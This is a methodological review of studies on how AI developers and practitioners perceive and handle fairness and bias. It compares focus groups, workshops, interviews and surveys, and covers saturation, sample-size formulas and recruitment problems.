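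Mishra and Khazanchi analysed the notes in two ways: thematic analysis, in which they read and labelled the notes, and topic modelling, using a statistical method called latent Dirichlet allocation. This method assumes that every document is a mixture of topics and that every topic is a set of words with different probabilities. It then uses the word counts to infer the topics that would best explain them. If "sample", "population" and "skewed" often occur in the same documents, for example, the method will tend to put them in one topic. The topic modelling adds little support to the themes because the method suits large collections such as newspaper archives, not a few hundred short notes, and because Mishra and Khazanchi don't explain how they combined its output with their own reading.

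The researchers identified six themes, then matched them to accounts of what makes a procedure fair, including Leventhal's six components from 1980.

| Theme | What the developers raised | Leventhal's component |
|---|---|---|
| Bias mitigation | Testing on held-out data, looking for patterns in the model's errors, comparing predictions across groups | Bias suppression |
| Data | Where the data come from and whether they represent the population | Consistency, representativeness |
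| Model design | Choosing a suitable algorithm, and approaching the evaluation as a "blank slate" | Correctability |
| Model validity | Whether the model meets its objective, code review by colleagues, explainable models | Accuracy, correctability |
| Business rules | Requirements, constraints, ethics and privacy | Ethicality |
| User interaction | Explaining the model to users and taking in their feedback | Ethicality |

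Mishra and Khazanchi conclude from this match that procedural justice can explain how developers perceive fairness. Procedural justice concerns the rules and steps that lead to a decision, while distributive justice concerns who gets what. Statistical parity, which compares the shares of men and women on a shortlist, is a distributive criterion. If the conclusion is right, most fairness metrics would measure something other than what developers have in mind.

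The evidence for it is weak, however, more because of how the questions were asked than because of the number of participants. All three questions came with an instruction to think broadly, including about "individual behaviors and processes" from past projects and team meetings, and the third asked for practices and tools. People told to think about processes will mostly write about processes, and developers asked about development will name its stages, which roughly match the six themes.

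Some of the answers were about outcomes. Developers at one or more of the companies used a Microsoft tool to keep accuracy and recall similar across protected groups. Recall is the share of truly positive cases that a model finds, and equal recall across groups is also called equality of opportunity. Comparing predictions across groups is also a check on outcomes. Mishra and Khazanchi's definition of perceived fairness also requires systems to be impartial to all users "in their outcomes".

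The matching step was also unlikely to fail, because Leventhal's components are broad enough that almost any remark about building software fits one of them. Mishra and Khazanchi did not try the same exercise with distributive justice. They put a remark about picking an algorithm to suit unbalanced data under "correctability", which means having ways to correct flawed decisions. Another quoted remark, about a model for winning freight customers, has no obvious connection with fairness between groups. Users had expected a definite yes or no on whether to call a customer, and the developers needed some time to explain that the model didn't work that way.

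A sharper test of whether developers judge fairness by process would ask the group which of two teams is fairer. One team uses representative data, documents every step and has colleagues review the code, but its model shortlists women half as often as men. The other team does none of this, but its model shortlists women and men at the same rate. Developers who judge by process should defend the first team, though they might change their minds if someone objects.

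The most interesting disagreement in the study appears in the table of quotations. One participant said that if the incoming data are skewed towards a group, the results will be too. Another said that if the data are unbalanced but the model adds no skew of its own, "it is fair". The remarks reflect different views of who is responsible for a biased result, and Amazon's recruiting tool would be fair by the second. Mishra and Khazanchi list them one after the other as evidence for the same theme, without discussing the disagreement. They don't report whether the two participants worked at the same company or whether anyone replied.

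The researchers call the work a pilot and a work in progress, and propose a large survey as a next step. The six themes are a useful source of candidate questions for a survey. They are limited evidence of how developers judge fairness, because they mostly reflect what nine developers thought of when a researcher asked them to list things.

### What came up without asking about fairness

For *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers* (2026), Fantus, Li and colleagues held two focus groups in a more conventional format. They met over Microsoft Teams in 2024 with 13 people from five American academic institutions, whose projects included predicting surgical outcomes and analysing medical images. Seven were graduate students or research assistants, five were research faculty and one was a programmer. The discussions lasted 60 to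 90 minutes. The lead author, who has a background in bioethics, moderated and knew none of the participants beforehand.

The sample questions in the published guide cover how much participants know about AI ethics, what concerns they have when conducting research, and how their teams discuss those concerns. None of them mentions bias, yet bias and under-representation in the training data came out as the main ethical obstacle. This is better evidence that developers care about the problem than agreement with a survey item on fairness would be, although people who accept an invitation to discuss AI ethics with a bioethicist may well expect bias to come up.

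In a focus group, participants can build on each other's points. In one exchange, a participant working on radiation therapy said that a model built purely on the data they had collected seemed "not very fair for Black people or Asian people". Another agreed that most data come from Europeans, then turned to the choice of metric and explained how a standard correction could leave the gap in place. If few patients in a dataset have a disease, a model can score well by classifying nearly everyone as healthy. Developers can correct for this by giving the positive cases more weight, but if those cases are mostly from white patients, the model may learn to spot the disease on white skin and miss it on darker skin. The proposed remedies included pooling data with other institutions, using checklists, and testing models on critical scenarios.

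Another participant didn't see these as ethical issues and preferred to concentrate on accuracy, saying "I'm not really focused on ethics". Fantus and colleagues suggest that such researchers would benefit from learning to tell ethical issues from technical ones. That may be true, but someone who treats poor results on darker skin as an accuracy problem may still fix it. That developer would give low scores on a fairness questionnaire even while reducing bias.

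Three researchers independently coded roughly 70 pages of transcript, met to settle their differences, and looked for remarks that went against the emerging themes. This procedure is more careful than Mishra and Khazanchi's, but readers still depend on how the researchers present what participants said. In the body of the article, a participant says that, for lack of training, "I don't even know what the problems are". The summary table appears to quote the same remark as "sometimes I don't even know", which changes the meaning by adding "sometimes", and joins it to a tidied version of something the person said later.

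One participant kept silent while the others described how they learned about ethics, and spoke only when prompted. Fantus and colleagues rightly treat the silence as a finding, since it points to a gap in training that a more talkative group would have hidden. However, the article gives the same participant number to someone who described learning about ethics from journal reviewers. Either one of the labels is wrong or the participant knew more than their answer when prompted suggested.

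The researchers stopped after the second group because they heard no substantially new themes. Krueger and Casey find that new themes usually stop appearing after three or four groups with one kind of participant. Both of these groups mixed faculty and students, who might well have different things to say.

### Workshops across job roles

For *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*, Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) used workshops to study how people in different jobs work together on fairness. They interviewed 17 practitioners and then held five workshops with 12 people, six of whom they had already interviewed. The 23 participants came from 17 companies and included data scientists, product managers, engineers, user-experience designers and subject-matter experts.

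The first two workshops began with the interview findings, which participants could confirm or dispute. In a "speed boat" exercise, the group then picked one obstacle to collaboration from a list drawn from the interviews, imagined being in the same boat, and named the tailwinds and headwinds that would help or hinder them. The researchers saw that participants needed more room to explore what good collaboration would look like, so they changed the task for the other three workshops. Each person filled in a "journey map" beforehand, showing the phases of AI development on their team, who took part in each, what they did about fairness and what went wrong. In the session, participants spent half an hour presenting their maps and another half hour building a joint map of an ideal process.

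Filling in the maps at home has an advantage over an open discussion because each person commits to an account before hearing anyone else's. People also have to be specific. While filling in a map, one subject-matter expert realised that some co-workers were unaware of representational harms, which concern how a system portrays people. A general question about obstacles might not have brought that out.

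The drawbacks are in the second half. Participants have to agree on a single joint map, but Krueger warns against pressing a focus group towards consensus, because the researcher wants the range of opinions. Drawing an ideal map also shifts the discussion from what teams do to what they wish they did. The speed-boat list, like the answer choices in a survey, limits people to obstacles that the researchers already know about.

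Deng and colleagues analysed about 23 hours of recordings from the interviews and workshops, but not the maps. Their two main findings are tactics they call "bridging" and "piggybacking". In bridging, people help colleagues in different jobs understand each other, for example when a data scientist and user researchers write a glossary that explains fairness metrics through real situations in a healthcare service. In piggybacking, they attach fairness to something the company already takes seriously. According to the interviews, one data scientist's team, after several refusals, got its fairness questions into the privacy assessment that every product team had to complete before a launch.

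The workshops also had people in different jobs talk to each other. In one conversation, a product manager said that numbers from a fairness toolkit made it much easier to convince data scientists. A user-experience designer agreed and said that scores were a common tactic. The product manager also admitted that scores meant "losing a lot of nuances of fairness". In another conversation, a software engineer and a subject-matter expert wanted teams to address fairness throughout development, and the expert complained of discussing it "almost like an empty gesture at the beginning of each season".

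Although they were called workshops, these sessions come closer to what Morgan means by a focus group than those of Mishra and Khazanchi, whose participants mostly wrote while the researchers analysed the writing. But the workshops were tiny, with three participants in three of them and only two in two others. In the exchanges that Deng and colleagues report, the participants almost always agree. They had all worked on fairness already and felt that others undervalued the work, so they may have shared the same views. But they also worked for different companies, so a data scientist from one could not dispute a designer's account of what happened at another.

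### Colleagues or strangers

Participants from the same company are best placed to correct one another's accounts, as the product manager did in the résumé example. They know the same systems and can reconstruct together who noticed a problem and who decided to release the model anyway. This is the strongest reason to use a focus group to study how a team handles bias in practice. Each of Mishra and Khazanchi's groups came from one company, so it is a pity that their study reports no exchanges between participants.

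Participants may hold back in front of coworkers. One engineer told Deng and colleagues that, as a woman of colour, she felt uncomfortable lecturing others on why fairness should be a priority. She probably wouldn't have said this with her coworkers on the call. Smithson (2000), in *Using and analysing focus groups*, noticed something similar in 14 British groups of young adults discussing work and family. Members of ethnic minorities raised race or ethnicity only in groups where most participants belonged to their own minority. If a group of six includes one Black engineer and nobody mentions race, race may still be an issue on the team.

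Smithson's transcripts also show how easily a confident speaker can silence a dissenting one. Several men are joking that a father would have nothing to do with three months of paternity leave. One of them, Colin, begins "Well there again...", but another man continues the joke before he can finish. The final report could easily present the joke as the group's view. Participants with children tended to dominate discussions of childcare, and the others deferred to them as experts. In a group of developers, the others could defer in the same way to the one person who has taken a course on fairness.

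Moderators can thank a dominant speaker and ask to hear from others, or address a quiet person by name. In the same group, Smithson turned to a quiet father of five and got detailed views on nursery education. Writing also helps because everybody can type at once, which is the best argument for Mishra and Khazanchi's whiteboard. All of this is harder online, where people can't easily see who is about to speak. Alaqra and Pettersson (2024), in *How to Facilitate Interaction in Remote Focus Groups*, found little guidance in the research literature on getting remote participants to interact.

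Differences in seniority are harder for a moderator to manage. A student who thinks the professor's dataset is biased is unlikely to say so in front of the professor or anyone who might tell the professor. Fantus and colleagues acknowledge the possible power imbalance in their mixed groups of students and faculty, and say that the facilitator set ground rules. Separate groups would have been better. With seven students and five faculty, they could have run one group of each, but they would have had no second group of either kind for comparison. Where separate groups are impossible, Kitzinger recommends a short questionnaire or a private word with the researcher after the session, so that people can add what they held back.

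Confidentiality is a problem in every focus group because the researcher cannot promise that the participants will keep quiet. Krueger and Casey advise using individual interviews if people could come to harm by speaking openly. A developer who describes an unfixed bias in a hiring product, for example, may be describing evidence for a lawsuit like the one against Workday. Removing names from the published article doesn't do much to stop people in the same company from identifying participants. Mishra and Khazanchi thank the participants' managers for helping to make the study possible, so at least some managers presumably knew who had attended.

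Mixed groups ease several of these worries. Nobody's boss is there, so people can complain about their employer, and they can discover that problems they thought were specific to their organisation are common. Participants can also compare solutions. When a designer in one of the workshops described using company hackathons to interest engineers in fairness, two data scientists from other organisations wanted to try the same. But participants still have to protect their employers' secrets, and Deng and colleagues told them in advance that they wouldn't have to reveal any. People in mixed groups are therefore likely to speak more frankly about their feelings but give less detail about their products.

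Mixed groups are also harder to assemble. Deng and colleagues invited all 17 of their interviewees to a workshop, and six came. The researchers then advertised for new people and received 42 responses. Nineteen of those people answered the scheduling email, and six took part. Turnout was low even though the pay was $35 an hour. The researchers attribute this to the sensitivity of the topic and the difficulty of finding a time that suited people in different companies and jobs.

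Recruiting from a single employer doesn't guarantee attendance either. At Mishra and Khazanchi's first company, three of the five people who had committed came, and at the railroad three of eleven did. They don't know how many had committed at the third company. The eight people missing at the railroad may have had a deadline, or they may have thought fairness was a waste of time, in which case the group lost the disagreement it needed. Krueger and Casey say that attracting people with no interest in the subject is one of the main difficulties of focus groups. They recommend personal invitations, a reminder the day before, and payment or a meal. Researchers can also invite more people than they need. Fantus and colleagues let participants choose the time through an anonymous poll, paid each $20, and had no withdrawals. But they had recruited partly through their own contacts, which helps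 fill a session but makes it harder to know whom the group represents.

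## What surveys gain in breadth and focus groups in depth

Two focus groups with 13 people can show how some developers reason about a biased dataset, but not how many reason that way. A survey of several hundred people can estimate how common an opinion is, but only if the researcher knew to ask about it.

### Checking for bias without demographic data

To compare its model's results for men and women, a team has to know each person's gender, and many teams don't. In a survey by Holstein and colleagues, 70% of the respondents who were asked said that tools for checking fairness without individual demographic data would be "very" or "extremely" useful. This was close to the highest rating for any of the 14 kinds of support in the survey. The question went to 69% of the 267 respondents, so about 129 people gave one of these answers, which shows that the need was not limited to a few teams.

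The figure doesn't show why the data are missing, though, and the reason determines what kind of tool would help. The interviews that came before the survey explain much more. In American schools, district policies and a federal privacy law typically stop companies from collecting such data about individual pupils. A few teams tried to use coarser figures, such as the make-up of a whole region or organisation, but soon gave up for lack of time and staff. One interviewee said that even good figures for a school can mislead, because perhaps only the gifted pupils use the product. A team working on automated hiring built a program that guessed people's sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, then decided against using it. Interviewees also worried that such guesses would have biases of their own, so teams would have to audit the guessing tool as well.

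All of these people could honestly have ticked "very useful" on a survey while needing different things. A better name-guesser might have helped the hiring team, but it could get a school software company into trouble. A survey could count how many teams face each obstacle, but researchers first had to hear what the obstacles were.

Holstein and colleagues used one-to-one interviews to learn how developers handle bias. In a focus group, a developer's colleague on the hiring team might have added that the personnel department had recorded gender all along, but nobody had asked for the data.

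Open questions can also expose a doubtful assumption in a closed one. The survey item assumes that a team would compare groups if it had the data. In *Experts' View on Challenges and Needs for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence* (Fenu, Galici and Marras, 2022), 136 researchers and practitioners who work on AI for education answered open questions in writing, and some also gave interviews. One pointed out that ethnicity sometimes doesn't directly cause the differences in how students use educational software, and that the cause may be related experiences, such as feeling uncomfortable in class because of discrimination. Another wasn't sure whether to include gender, which might be irrelevant, though a team might need the data to prove that. A third thought that explaining a system's fairness to students would draw their attention to demographics and cause "stereotype threat", the fear of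 confirming a stereotype about one's own group, while others believed that students had a right to know.

Few researchers would have thought to list these doubts as answer choices. But Fenu and colleagues don't report how many participants shared each doubt, so we can't tell whether the doubts are common in the field or came from only one or two participants.

Most researchers who study practitioners have chosen depth. In the review by Deng and colleagues, the 106 interview studies averaged 27 participants and the 26 workshop studies averaged 12. In total, the interviews reached roughly 2,900 people, the workshops 300 and the 28 surveys 5,600, so the surveys reached about twice as many people as the interviews with about a quarter as many studies. The review does not count focus groups separately. Eighteen of the workshop studies also used interviews, and only three of the 161 studies used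 contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people while they work.

### How easily a small study misses a view

A simple formula gives an idea of what 12 or 27 people can reveal. Suppose that a share p of all developers holds some view, and that a researcher talks to n developers chosen independently of one another. The chance that any one of them doesn't hold the view is 1 − p. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance that at least one does is:

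1 − (1 − p)^n

If 20% of developers hold a view, a group of nine chosen at random has an 87% chance of including at least one of them, since the chance that none of the nine holds it is 0.8^9, or about 13%. For a view held by 5%, the chance of including someone who holds it falls to 37%.

| People in the study | View held by 5% | View held by 10% | View held by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (one focus group) | 23% | 41% | 67% |
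| 9 (three groups of three) | 37% | 61% | 87% |
| 12 (average workshop study) | 46% | 72% | 93% |
| 27 (average interview study) | 75% | 94% | over 99% |

If 5% of practitioners hold a view, a survey of 267 would include about 13 of them on average, and almost certainly at least one. But if the questionnaire has no question on the subject, the researcher may never learn of the view.

Researchers can also turn the formula around to find how many people they need. In *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research*, a review of methods for settling sample sizes, Hennink and Kaiser (2022) list a version published by Galvin in 2015:

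n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p)

Here P is the chance of discovery the researcher wants, and ln is the natural logarithm. A researcher needs 14 participants for a 95% chance of hearing a view held by 20% of people, and 59 for a view held by 5%.

Hearing a view once may not be enough. Van Rijnsoever (2017), in *(I Can't Get No) Saturation*, points out that repetition protects against false information, which people may give by accident, out of self-interest or to look good. Fugard and Potts (2015), in *Supporting thinking on sample sizes for thematic analyses*, let researchers choose how many times they want to hear a view. If 10% of people hold a view, a researcher needs 29 participants for an 80% chance of hearing it at least twice, and the same number gives a 95% chance of hearing it at least once.

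People may also hold a view without voicing it. According to van Rijnsoever, the chance of discovering information depends on whether a person has it, whether they are willing and able to share it, and whether the researcher notices. If 20% of developers think their company ignores bias, but only half of those would say so in front of colleagues, the relevant share is 10%, and the chance of hearing it from at least one of nine people falls from 87% to 61%. However, the formula doesn't account for people in a group reminding one another of things.

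The assumption that participants are independent is a bigger problem for focus groups. Colleagues on a team work with the same data and the same manager, and have probably sat through the same company training. If one of them says that the company doesn't record gender, the other two already know it and add nothing. The nine developers in Mishra and Khazanchi's 2023 study included three from each of three companies. If colleagues always shared the same view, the nine would count as only three people. The chance of hearing a view held by 20% would then be 49%, not 87%, and for a view held by 5% it would be 14%, not 37%. The true chances lie in between, probably near the low end for facts about an employer, such as whether anybody checks for bias before a release, and higher for personal opinions about what is fair.

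This is one reason to count groups rather than people. In *What about N?*, a study of how researchers report sample sizes, Carlsen and Glenton (2011) note that most guidance treats the group as the unit of analysis. By that standard, Mishra and Khazanchi had a sample of three, and Fantus and colleagues, who studied medical AI developers, had a sample of two. Carlsen and Glenton also cite an experiment by Fern in which two groups of four people produced more information than one group of eight.

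Researchers can improve these odds by choosing participants well. Van Rijnsoever simulated picking people at random and picking only people who each had at least one new idea to add. When most ideas were rare, the second method needed far fewer participants to hear them all, but each idea came up less often, which left less protection against false information. In a study of hiring software that already includes five data scientists, a lawyer or a recruiter would probably be a better addition than a sixth.

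Some qualitative researchers dislike such calculations. Braun and Clarke, who developed a widely used form of thematic analysis, replied to Fugard and Potts that the tool rests on flawed assumptions and a quantitative logic at odds with exploratory research. They feared that funders and reviewers would use it to judge studies. Hennink and Kaiser object that these formulas typically need a random sample and a known value of p, when researchers often have neither. They think the mathematics may make studies look more scientific than they are. These are good reasons not to treat the formula as proof that a sample was large enough. It is still useful as a warning, since researchers cannot report a view that no participant holds, and people tend to overestimate how much of a profession nine people represent.

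### What claims of saturation add and hide

Researchers usually justify a small sample by saturation, the point at which further participants add no new themes. They can recognise it only after analysing some data, so several teams have re-examined finished studies to see when it occurred. In *What Influences Saturation?*, Hennink, Kaiser and Weber (2019) did this with ten focus groups in which South Asian adults in Atlanta had discussed diet, exercise and diabetes. The researchers recorded when each of their 50 codes, the labels for issues that participants raised, first appeared. The first group produced 30 codes, the second added 12, and the next four added the last eight. Four groups were enough for 94% of the codes, and randomly reordering the groups gave almost the same result.

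Other estimates are similar. *Riddle me this*, a guide from the research organisation FHI 360, draws on 40 focus groups with African-American men in North Carolina about how they seek health care. It suggests that two to three groups capture about 80% of themes, and three to six about 90%. Hennink and Kaiser's review found that saturation mostly took four to eight focus groups or 9 to 17 interviews. In *Sample Sizes for 10 Types of Qualitative Data Analysis*, Wutich, Beresford and Bernard (2024) estimate that it takes four groups or nine interviews.

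The 94% is a share of the 50 codes that ten groups eventually produced, so it leaves out any views about diabetes that South Asians in Atlanta hold but nobody voiced in the groups. Also, 21 of the 50 codes came from the moderator's discussion guide, and all 21 appeared in the first two groups. This is expected when a moderator asks every group about the same topics, such as exercise.

The breadth of the codes also affects how soon a study reaches saturation. The quickest interview study in Hennink and Kaiser's review, which looked for broad categories, reached it after five interviews. Mishra and Khazanchi's six themes from 2023 included "data" and "model design". Themes that broad would reach saturation almost at once, because any group of developers will mention data.

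Rare issues tend to come up late in a series of focus groups. In Hennink and colleagues' Atlanta study, 22 of the 27 most common codes appeared in the first group, but 15 of the 23 less common ones appeared only later. Fantus and colleagues stopped after two groups because they heard little that was new. If Hennink and colleagues had done the same, they would have missed eight codes, five of them less common ones. This is worrying for research on fairness, because few developers may have come across a problem that affects a small minority of users.

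Hennink and colleagues also tracked what they learned about selected issues from each group, and found that they heard about an issue much sooner than they understood it. For instance, all kinds of participants described obstacles to exercise, but young men spoke of putting their education first, and young women of needing someone to go to classes with. For most of these issues, the researchers were still learning something new in the fifth group or later, by which time they had heard from younger and older people of both sexes. A second group of each type sometimes added more, but a third rarely did.

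"We have no demographic data" is the same kind of issue. It would probably come up in the first focus group with developers, and a researcher who only counted new codes could consider it covered, but the school-software company and the hiring company would have different reasons for saying it. A researcher who wanted to hear separately from developers and product managers in hiring, medicine and speech recognition would need 6 to 12 groups for the six types of participant. That estimate assumes that developers behave like the people in these tests. Nearly all the tests came from health research, and none of their focus groups consisted of software developers.

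Readers often can't check a claim of saturation. Carlsen and Glenton examined 220 focus-group studies that health journals published in 2008. In 183 of them (83%), the researchers gave no reason for the number of groups. Another 28 claimed saturation, but 15 of these claims were unconvincing, often because the researchers had fixed the number of groups in advance. None of the researchers reported how many groups they had run without hearing anything new before they stopped. Hennink and Kaiser cite this review as finding that 83% of the studies used saturation to justify their sample, but that is the share that gave no reason. Braun and Clarke have also challenged the habit of treating saturation as an unquestioned test of sample size.

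### Combining the methods, and in which order

Many researchers use both methods because each is weak where the other is strong. In Carlsen and Glenton's review, 61% of the studies combined focus groups with another method. The order matters because the second stage can correct only some of the first one's faults.

The most common advice is to interview practitioners before surveying them, as Holstein and colleagues did. The survey can then show whether an experience that a few people described is widespread among the respondents, but its answer choices will leave out anything the interviews missed. If the choices come from interviews with nine independently chosen developers, there is a 63% chance that they omit a view held by one developer in twenty.

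Some researchers hold discussions first to help them build a scale, a set of questions whose combined score measures something nobody can observe directly, such as how fair a person thinks a system is. Researchers usually define the concept, divide it into parts and write several questions for each part. They then give the questions to many people and check whether the answers to questions about the same part are correlated.

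Mishra and Khazanchi (2025), in *Perceived Fairness and the Machine Learning Development Process*, have taken the first steps. They began with their three focus groups, for which 20 people had signed up and nine came. They combined the six themes from these groups with a review of the research on fairness and with theories of justice in organisations. From this they derived three attributes of perceived fairness, divided into 11 parts:

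| Attribute | Parts |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Traceability, explainability, fidelity (how well an explanation matches what the model does) |
| Accountability | Accuracy, consistency, correctability, ethicality, governance |
| Representativeness | How well the development process, the training of the models and the interpretation of their outputs reflect the target population |

Mishra and Khazanchi have proposed definitions but left the questionnaire and its testing to future work, so nobody yet knows whether developers' answers would fall into these three attributes.

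It is also unclear how much the focus groups contributed. The table includes accuracy, consistency, correctability, ethicality and representativeness, which are five of Leventhal's six components of a fair procedure. It omits the sixth, bias suppression, although bias mitigation was one of the six themes from the focus groups. None of the 11 parts directly covers whether a system's results are similar for different groups of people. The closest is the part about training, which concerns whether models learn the patterns of the target population "accurately and fairly". Asking people whether something is fair isn't a useful way to measure perceived fairness unless the questionnaire explains what "fair" means.

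Testing the questions on several hundred developers would fix some of this. If developers don't distinguish traceability from explainability, for example, they will answer the two sets of questions almost identically, and the researchers can merge the sets. But a test can only remove or rearrange existing questions. If developers care most about equal results, the researchers wouldn't learn that from the scores. They would need to talk to more people, preferably in a discussion that doesn't steer participants towards process.

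Starting with a survey lets researchers reach many people and then interview some of them in more depth. Between September and December 2021, Fenu and colleagues emailed 2,175 people who had published at any of eight conferences on educational technology or in a special journal issue on fairness. Of these, 136 (6%) completed at least one section of the survey beyond the background questions. Twenty-nine respondents left an email address to say they were willing to talk further, and the researchers held 28 half-hour interviews in January 2022.

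Surveying practitioners before interviewing them lets the interviewer ask about their written answers. One respondent wrote that it was hard to collect data representative of different countries and universities. In the interview, the same person added that most research focuses on certain countries and is in English, so its findings fit some educational systems better than others.

The interviews couldn't make up for the people who never replied. The 29 volunteers were about 1% of those the researchers had emailed, and they had opted in to both the survey and the interview, so people uninterested in fairness could have dropped out at either stage. The researchers also describe the interviews as confirming the survey answers, but the interviewees were the same people who had given those answers. Hearing the same opinion from someone in December and January shows that the opinion is stable,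 but not that others share it.

This study also gained less breadth than its size suggests. The main questions were open, and Fenu and colleagues report the answers in phrases such as "several participants" and "a segment". With 136 sets of answers, they could have counted, for example, how many participants doubted that large-scale data collection would solve the problem. The number would have been useful because this doubt was one of the main ways the participants differed from the wider AI field. A short second survey, with closed questions based on the open answers, could also have provided it.

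In *Advancing Data Equity*, Cunningham, Shao and colleagues (2025) followed a survey with a focus group. In late 2023, 47 people in the United States who work on data for language software answered 27 questions, eight of them open-ended. This breadth is modest, and the 48.94% of respondents reported as having intermediate expertise were only 23 people. In March 2024, two of the researchers led a focus group in which five practitioners discussed what the survey results meant.

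Asking practitioners to interpret the figures is a good idea, and few of the other researchers have tried it. A focus group like this could have told Holstein and colleagues why so many respondents wanted to check for bias without demographic data. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge the limits of a single group. They did not aim for saturation, and say the group offers depth.

However, they wanted the group to corroborate the survey and reach a consensus, and they deliberately picked "critical practitioners", people who already thought critically about the subject. Five such people are well placed to explain why a company's commercial goals hinder fair data, but much less likely to explain why others see no problem. To find out why some of Holstein's respondents said that their teams gave fairness no priority, a researcher would have to hold a focus group with people like them.

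## How practitioners are recruited and who is left out

People whose teams ignore fairness are hard to find for a study of fairness. Researchers surveying doctors can often pick names at random from a register of licensed doctors, but nobody keeps a register of AI practitioners.

### No list to draw names from

A sampling frame is a list of the population from which researchers draw a sample. Baltes and Ralph (2020) write in *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* that there is "nothing like a phone book" of software developers for the world, or even for one country. AI practitioners are even harder to list because they also include product managers, designers and data collectors, whose job titles may not mention AI.

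The nearest substitutes for a full list of practitioners are the user lists of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and GitHub, where programmers store and share code. A random sample of GitHub users largely misses developers whose work never leaves their employer's servers. Fenu and colleagues built their own list from authors at conferences on educational technology, which left out people who build educational software but don't publish.

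A company can also give researchers a list of its staff. They can then draw a probability sample, in which everyone on the list has a known chance of selection, but the results apply only to that company, however large the sample.

Random selection is rare in software engineering research generally. Baltes and Ralph examined 120 articles from leading journals and conferences and found 204 cases where researchers had selected something to study, usually code. Only 17 of these selections were random, and in 11 of those, the researchers drew from a set they had not chosen randomly.

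### Personal contacts and the fear of exposure

Most researchers start with people they know. Asking those people to suggest others is called snowball sampling. Holstein and colleagues used it to find the 29 people for their main round of interviews. They emailed contacts at more than 30 major companies and asked them to pass the invitation on to anyone working on machine-learning products, at their own company or elsewhere. At the end of each interview, they asked for more names.

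The researchers also searched the news for reports of biased products and wrote to members of the teams that had made them. This was a sensible way to find people with relevant experience, but those teams also had the most to lose by talking, and many people declined. Contacts often feared that the name of their team or company would leak to the press. Some distrusted researchers in general, and mentioned academics who had benefited from publicly criticising companies' products instead of helping to fix them. Others worried about giving away trade secrets while describing past projects.

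To reassure people, the researchers promised not to link any finding to a person, team or company. They would keep the recordings within the research team, destroy them after transcription, and remove identifying details from the transcripts. Interviewees could also check their quotations before publication. All 29 interviewees agreed to be recorded, but they came from only ten companies. The researchers had contacts at 20 or more other companies where they interviewed no one.

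Promises of confidentiality limit what readers can learn. Holstein and colleagues quote only people who gave explicit permission, so the quotations may cover a narrower range of products than the interviews. Readers can see which interviewees were on the same team but not which teams were at the same company, so they can't tell whether similar complaints from two teams are about one employer.

Holstein and colleagues warn that their interviewees might be unusually motivated, which seems right, since many had put a lot of time into fairness even without their managers' support. The researchers therefore suggest reading many of the findings as barriers that remain even for people who are trying. That is fair, but it also means the study reveals little about people who aren't trying. For example, a team that has never compared its results for men and women won't report a lack of gender data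 as a problem.

Baltes and Ralph point out that snowballing also favours well-connected people and can keep a researcher within one small, tightly linked part of the population. An engineer at a small firm who knows nobody at a university or a large technology company is unlikely to receive an invitation.

A stricter version, respondent-driven sampling, reduces this problem. The researcher starts with a varied set of people who don't know one another, lets each recruit only about three others, continues for as many as 20 rounds, and then adjusts the results mathematically for the remaining bias. Researchers have used it to reach sex workers and people who inject drugs, and Baltes and Ralph see no reason it shouldn't reach software developers. Critics say it is much less accurate than its users believe. It would also depend on busy engineers replying to recruitment emails for as many as 20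 rounds.

Baldassarre, Gigante and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy AI in practice*, recruited through their contacts instead of posting their survey widely because they valued suitable participants over a large number. They emailed people they knew in industry and academia, explained whom they were looking for, and asked for help finding others. Participants had to have worked on AI systems, and either know the basic principles of trustworthy AI or have applied them at work. The researchers checked this with questions about each person's background.

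They also let participants either fill in the survey alone or answer the same questions in an interview, to suit people with tight schedules or in distant time zones. Twenty-three chose the survey and 11 the interview. Offering an anonymous alternative is a good idea because many practitioners refuse interviews for fear of exposure. However, the researchers pooled the two sets of answers, and people may be franker on an anonymous form than in a recorded conversation. Comparing the sets might have shown whether they were, although with so few participants the researchers could have detected only a large difference.

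The study excluded people who had never heard of trustworthy AI, who may be the most likely to release a biased product without noticing. Even among the 34 participants, only 13 had encountered fairness in their projects, fewer than had encountered privacy, transparency or security.

### Open calls, mailing lists and direct invitations

Researchers who want hundreds of answers usually run out of contacts. Baltes and Diehl (2017), in *Worse Than Spam*, describe how each of several other routes performed in a 2013 survey on how developers use sketches and diagrams, which had 394 participants. They recruited in four phases:

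| Phase | Approximate share of responses |
|---|---|
| Colleagues and contacts, who could pass the survey on | 12% |
| Social networks, developer forums and chat channels, with emails to companies | 17% |
| An article on a German news site for software developers | 43% |
| Well-known people on Twitter and a large LinkedIn group | 19% |

Recruiting through forums took Baltes and Diehl the most work. They also contacted companies picked at random from an online business directory, but most didn't answer, and one replied that its business was its priority. They conclude that researchers need a gatekeeper inside the organisation who can vouch for them. Their survey was about diagrams, a harmless subject, and companies are probably even less likely to forward one about discrimination.

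Baltes and Diehl then compared their participants with the 7,643 developers who had answered Stack Overflow's own survey that year. Their participants were older and more experienced, and 2.8% were women, compared with 4.8% in the other survey. But Stack Overflow's respondents had also volunteered, so neither group shows what developers are like in general.

Holstein and colleagues recruited people for their survey through contacts at more than 40 companies and through announcements on Twitter, on the forums of the data-science site Kaggle, and in groups on LinkedIn, Facebook, Reddit and Slack. In all, 287 people started the survey, but nobody can know how many others saw the announcements and ignored them.

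No census of AI practitioners exists, so researchers can't match a sample of them to census figures as they can with the general public. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) compared AI practitioners with the American public. For the public, the survey company Qualtrics supplied 743 people who matched the US census by gender, age, race, region and household income. The researchers found 156 practitioners through an open call on Twitter and another 19 through internal mailing lists at a large technology company. They asked the practitioners about their background but had to rely on their answers.

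The practitioner sample was 40% women and 2.2% Black, compared with 52% and 15% of the public sample. Practitioners were also more likely to describe themselves as liberal-leaning (52% against 26%), and Jakesch and colleagues calculate that this explains about 27% of the difference in how the two groups evaluated fairness. American AI practitioners may be that liberal overall, or liberal practitioners may be more likely to answer academics' calls on Twitter. The study's data can't settle which is true, so part of what looks like the profession's view may come from how the researchers recruited the sample.

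Jakesch and colleagues removed everyone who failed more than one attention check, which cut the census-matched public sample from 743 people to 516 and the practitioner sample from 175 to 140. If inattentive people differ from others in age or income, the remaining 516 match the census less closely than the original 743 did.

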